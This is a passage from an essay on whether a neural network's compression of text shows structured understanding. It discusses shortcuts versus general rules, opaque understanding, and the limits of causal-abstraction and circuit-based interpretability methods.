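A more moderate response is to draw a weaker conclusion. Compressing new text requires exploiting some regularity in it, so a network that compresses well has picked up some structure, though how deep that structure goes is an open question. On a billion bytes of Wikipedia, Chinchilla's compressed output was about 240 million bytes smaller than gzip's. Apart from whatever Chinchilla had stored from its training text, the extra saving must come from regularities that gzip misses because it uses only repeated strings and symbol frequencies.

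Freeborn also treats understanding as a matter of degree, ranging from pure memorisation to a compact model that works across many conditions. He starts from two reactions that both seem reasonable. One is that the models must have some understanding to succeed at such hard tasks, and the other is that they must have none to fail at such easy ones. If understanding can be partial and cover some areas better than others, the successes and failures are compatible.

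The weaker conclusion, that a model has some structure, is almost always true, and it holds even for gzip. Most people who ask about structure want to know whether a model will still be right when conditions change, and knowing that it has some structure does not settle that. Queloz and Beckmann say that understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, predicts new data more accurately and applies to a wider range of data. These three criteria can conflict, and only predictive accuracy can be read directly off the loss. For example, it is not obvious whether a very large network that predicts a great variety of text gives a deeper understanding than a one-line law that covers a single subject.

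The graded view predicts that as compression gets better, the range of changes that leave a network's answers correct should widen gradually, with partial success in between. A rule should not suddenly replace a shortcut, and there should be no later decline as training data are added.

### Data that make shortcuts expensive

A defender of the inference can instead argue that training favours simple but shallow solutions only temporarily. In a large and varied body of text, the bits lost to a shortcut's failures eventually outweigh the general rule's extra length, as they did with Marty's coloured digits. Queloz and Beckmann also point out that Newton's laws cover comets and tides, which Kepler's do not, so the advantage of the more general law grows with the number of subjects in the data.

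This response does the most to rescue the original inference, because it gives a reason to expect structured solutions to compress better. But "large" and "varied" have opposite effects on one kind of shallow solution. Suppose that learning to recognise a particular source, such as one website, takes 1,000 bits and then saves 0.01 bits on every label from it. The savings match the bits spent on learning the clue once that source has supplied 100,000 labels. Ten times as much text from the same sources would take many of them past this point, but if the extra text came from ten times as many sources, the amount per source would stay the same and none would be taken past it. The general rule is therefore protected by a limited amount of data per source, but some clues, such as British spelling, are common to thousands of sources and quickly save more bits than they take to learn.

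Marty and colleagues draw the surprising conclusion that limiting the training data can keep a learner using the general rule. Developers of large language models have mostly added data, from new and old sources at the same time, so the net effect on those models is unclear. Limiting the data also helps only if the network can learn the general rule, which transformers could not always do with nested brackets or long parities.

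This response predicts that adding text from a fixed set of sources should first reduce the errors that crude shortcuts cause, and later increase the errors on familiar kinds of question from unfamiliar sources. If the total amount of text is fixed, spreading it over more sources should delay the second stage. The other responses give no reason to expect a model to learn a general rule and then lose it as data are added.

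### Structure that people cannot read

The remaining response is that a solution can look shallow because people recognise structure only in forms they find easy to understand. Newton's laws are simple and highly predictive, but Queloz and Beckmann count large climate models and today's neural networks as cases of opaque understanding.

People's own understanding is sometimes opaque. A chess grandmaster may be unable to put her sense of a position into words, but it shows in how well she plays, and Freeborn points out that a physicist catches a ball without solving the equations of its flight. Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked disorderly until someone reordered the numbers. What looks like a collection of heuristics could likewise be a structure that nobody has found the right way to describe.

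Any failed search for structure can then count as a sign of opacity, so the response needs some other evidence of structure to be more than an excuse. Queloz and Beckmann list five signs of understanding: giving a principled explanation, predicting accurately, solving hard new cases, answering "what if" questions, and making errors that follow a pattern.

Two of these signs, patterned errors and explanation, are weak guides here. A network that classifies animals by their background makes perfectly patterned errors, so such errors do not distinguish a shortcut from a structured model with limits. Explanation is a good sign in people, and Queloz and Beckmann say that their signs work because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to show all of them without a mental model. But a language model trained on thousands of textbooks can produce a textbook explanation. Hard cases and "what if"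 questions are more useful, provided the tester picks ones where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

If a network has opaque structure, it should keep answering correctly through every change that breaks a plausible shortcut, while researchers who study its internals find no short description of how it does so. On the graded view, it should fail under some of these changes. But appealing to opaque structure weakens the simplicity premise. If the solution is long by every measure people use, simplicity in any familiar sense cannot explain why training found it. The premise could survive only as the claim that the solution is simple for the network, which would give an outside observer no reason to expect the network to have captured the structure of the world.

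### Whether looking inside replaces the premise

The further test in the example could examine the network's internals. Li and colleagues altered the representation of the board inside their Othello network, and its moves changed to match. They did not need to argue from compression or assume anything about what training selects. Such evidence seems to make the simplicity premise unnecessary, though that depends on how often it would also appear in a network that lacks the structure.

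Researchers often use a method called causal abstraction, which compares a network with a short algorithm that might describe it. One standard task is to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. A candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Researchers test it by replacing the part of the activations that is supposed to hold this variable with the same part from a sentence in which the other person gives. If the algorithm describes the network, the answer should switch to the other name. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

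A variable in an algorithm may be spread over many of a network's units, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations so that one part represents the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task can be matched to every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every output can be reached from every layer. Under these assumptions, the map can compute the answer itself and set the activations to values that produce it.

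The experiments showed the effect beyond what the theorem covers. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on the names task from Pythia language models with random weights. They also fitted the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which had never learned the task. In the probability example, a test that a network passes with or without the structure has a factor of 1, so the probability stays at 0.33.

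Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activations but cannot compute much. With linear maps, the score for the 410-million-weight model roughly followed the model's ability at the task and came close to perfect only after full training. So a test limited to linear maps can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. But this limit assumes that networks store information in linear form, and there is good evidence that they do not always do so. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade off the map's complexity against its accuracy, and they point out that an earlier debate about probes never settled the same question. One proposal from that debate was to count the length of the probe in bits, which is the same idea as the two-part code.

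One check that doesn't depend on choosing the right kind of map is to test the map on sentences whose names did not appear in its training sentences. The flexible map scored poorly on this test. A map that has to work on unseen cases is less able to do the task by itself.

The same problem arises outside neural networks. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that if carrying out a computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation, because its states can always be paired with the computation's states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts the usual reply that stricter conditions, such as requiring the right causes and counterfactual behaviour, would remove the difficulty. Swapping activations tests a condition of this kind, but the untrained Pythia models met it, so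 the restriction on the mapping has to come from somewhere else.

Even under strict rules, many explanations can fit one network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the XOR of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ. The network was small enough for them to try every sub-network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly alone, and on average about 536 ways to read the units of each as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that matched them. This gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method grew from 38 to 910,000.

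These counts are a serious problem for anyone who wants a single true account of how a network works, but they are less direct evidence about whether it uses a rule or a table. The inference to structure requires the explanations to agree only on whether the network applies a general rule, not on every gate. XOR has only four possible inputs, so its rule and its complete table are practically the same, and the experiment does not show whether the explanations would agree on this in a larger task. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several tasks at once, but the decline levelled off after four tasks.

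The obvious way to choose among the explanations is to take the simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) counts simplicity among the most important virtues of an explanation of a network, along with fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A step-by-step account of everything the network computes would be causal and testable, but far too complex to be a good explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to settle the choice. In their experiments it did not single out one explanation, and they question whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more unit.

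This preference is a rule for deciding which description of a finished network to accept. A researcher can follow it without believing that training favours anything, so it does not depend on the simplicity premise, which is a claim about what training produces and could be false. The results can still count against structure, as they did when a search for an addition algorithm in Llama found narrow rules instead. Evidence about mechanisms can therefore replace the premise, if the limits on the description are fixed in advance and the description holds up on new cases.

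The preference for short descriptions can still distort the findings. Suppose that a network applies a general rule to 95% of inputs and a shortcut to the rest. The shortest good description mentions only the rule, but someone may later need the network to be right on the other 5%. The choice of method can also affect the findings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that analysts make when they look for circuits, and the resulting circuits did not work as substitutes for one another. A single circuit reported as the mechanism may therefore partly reflect how the analyst looked for it.
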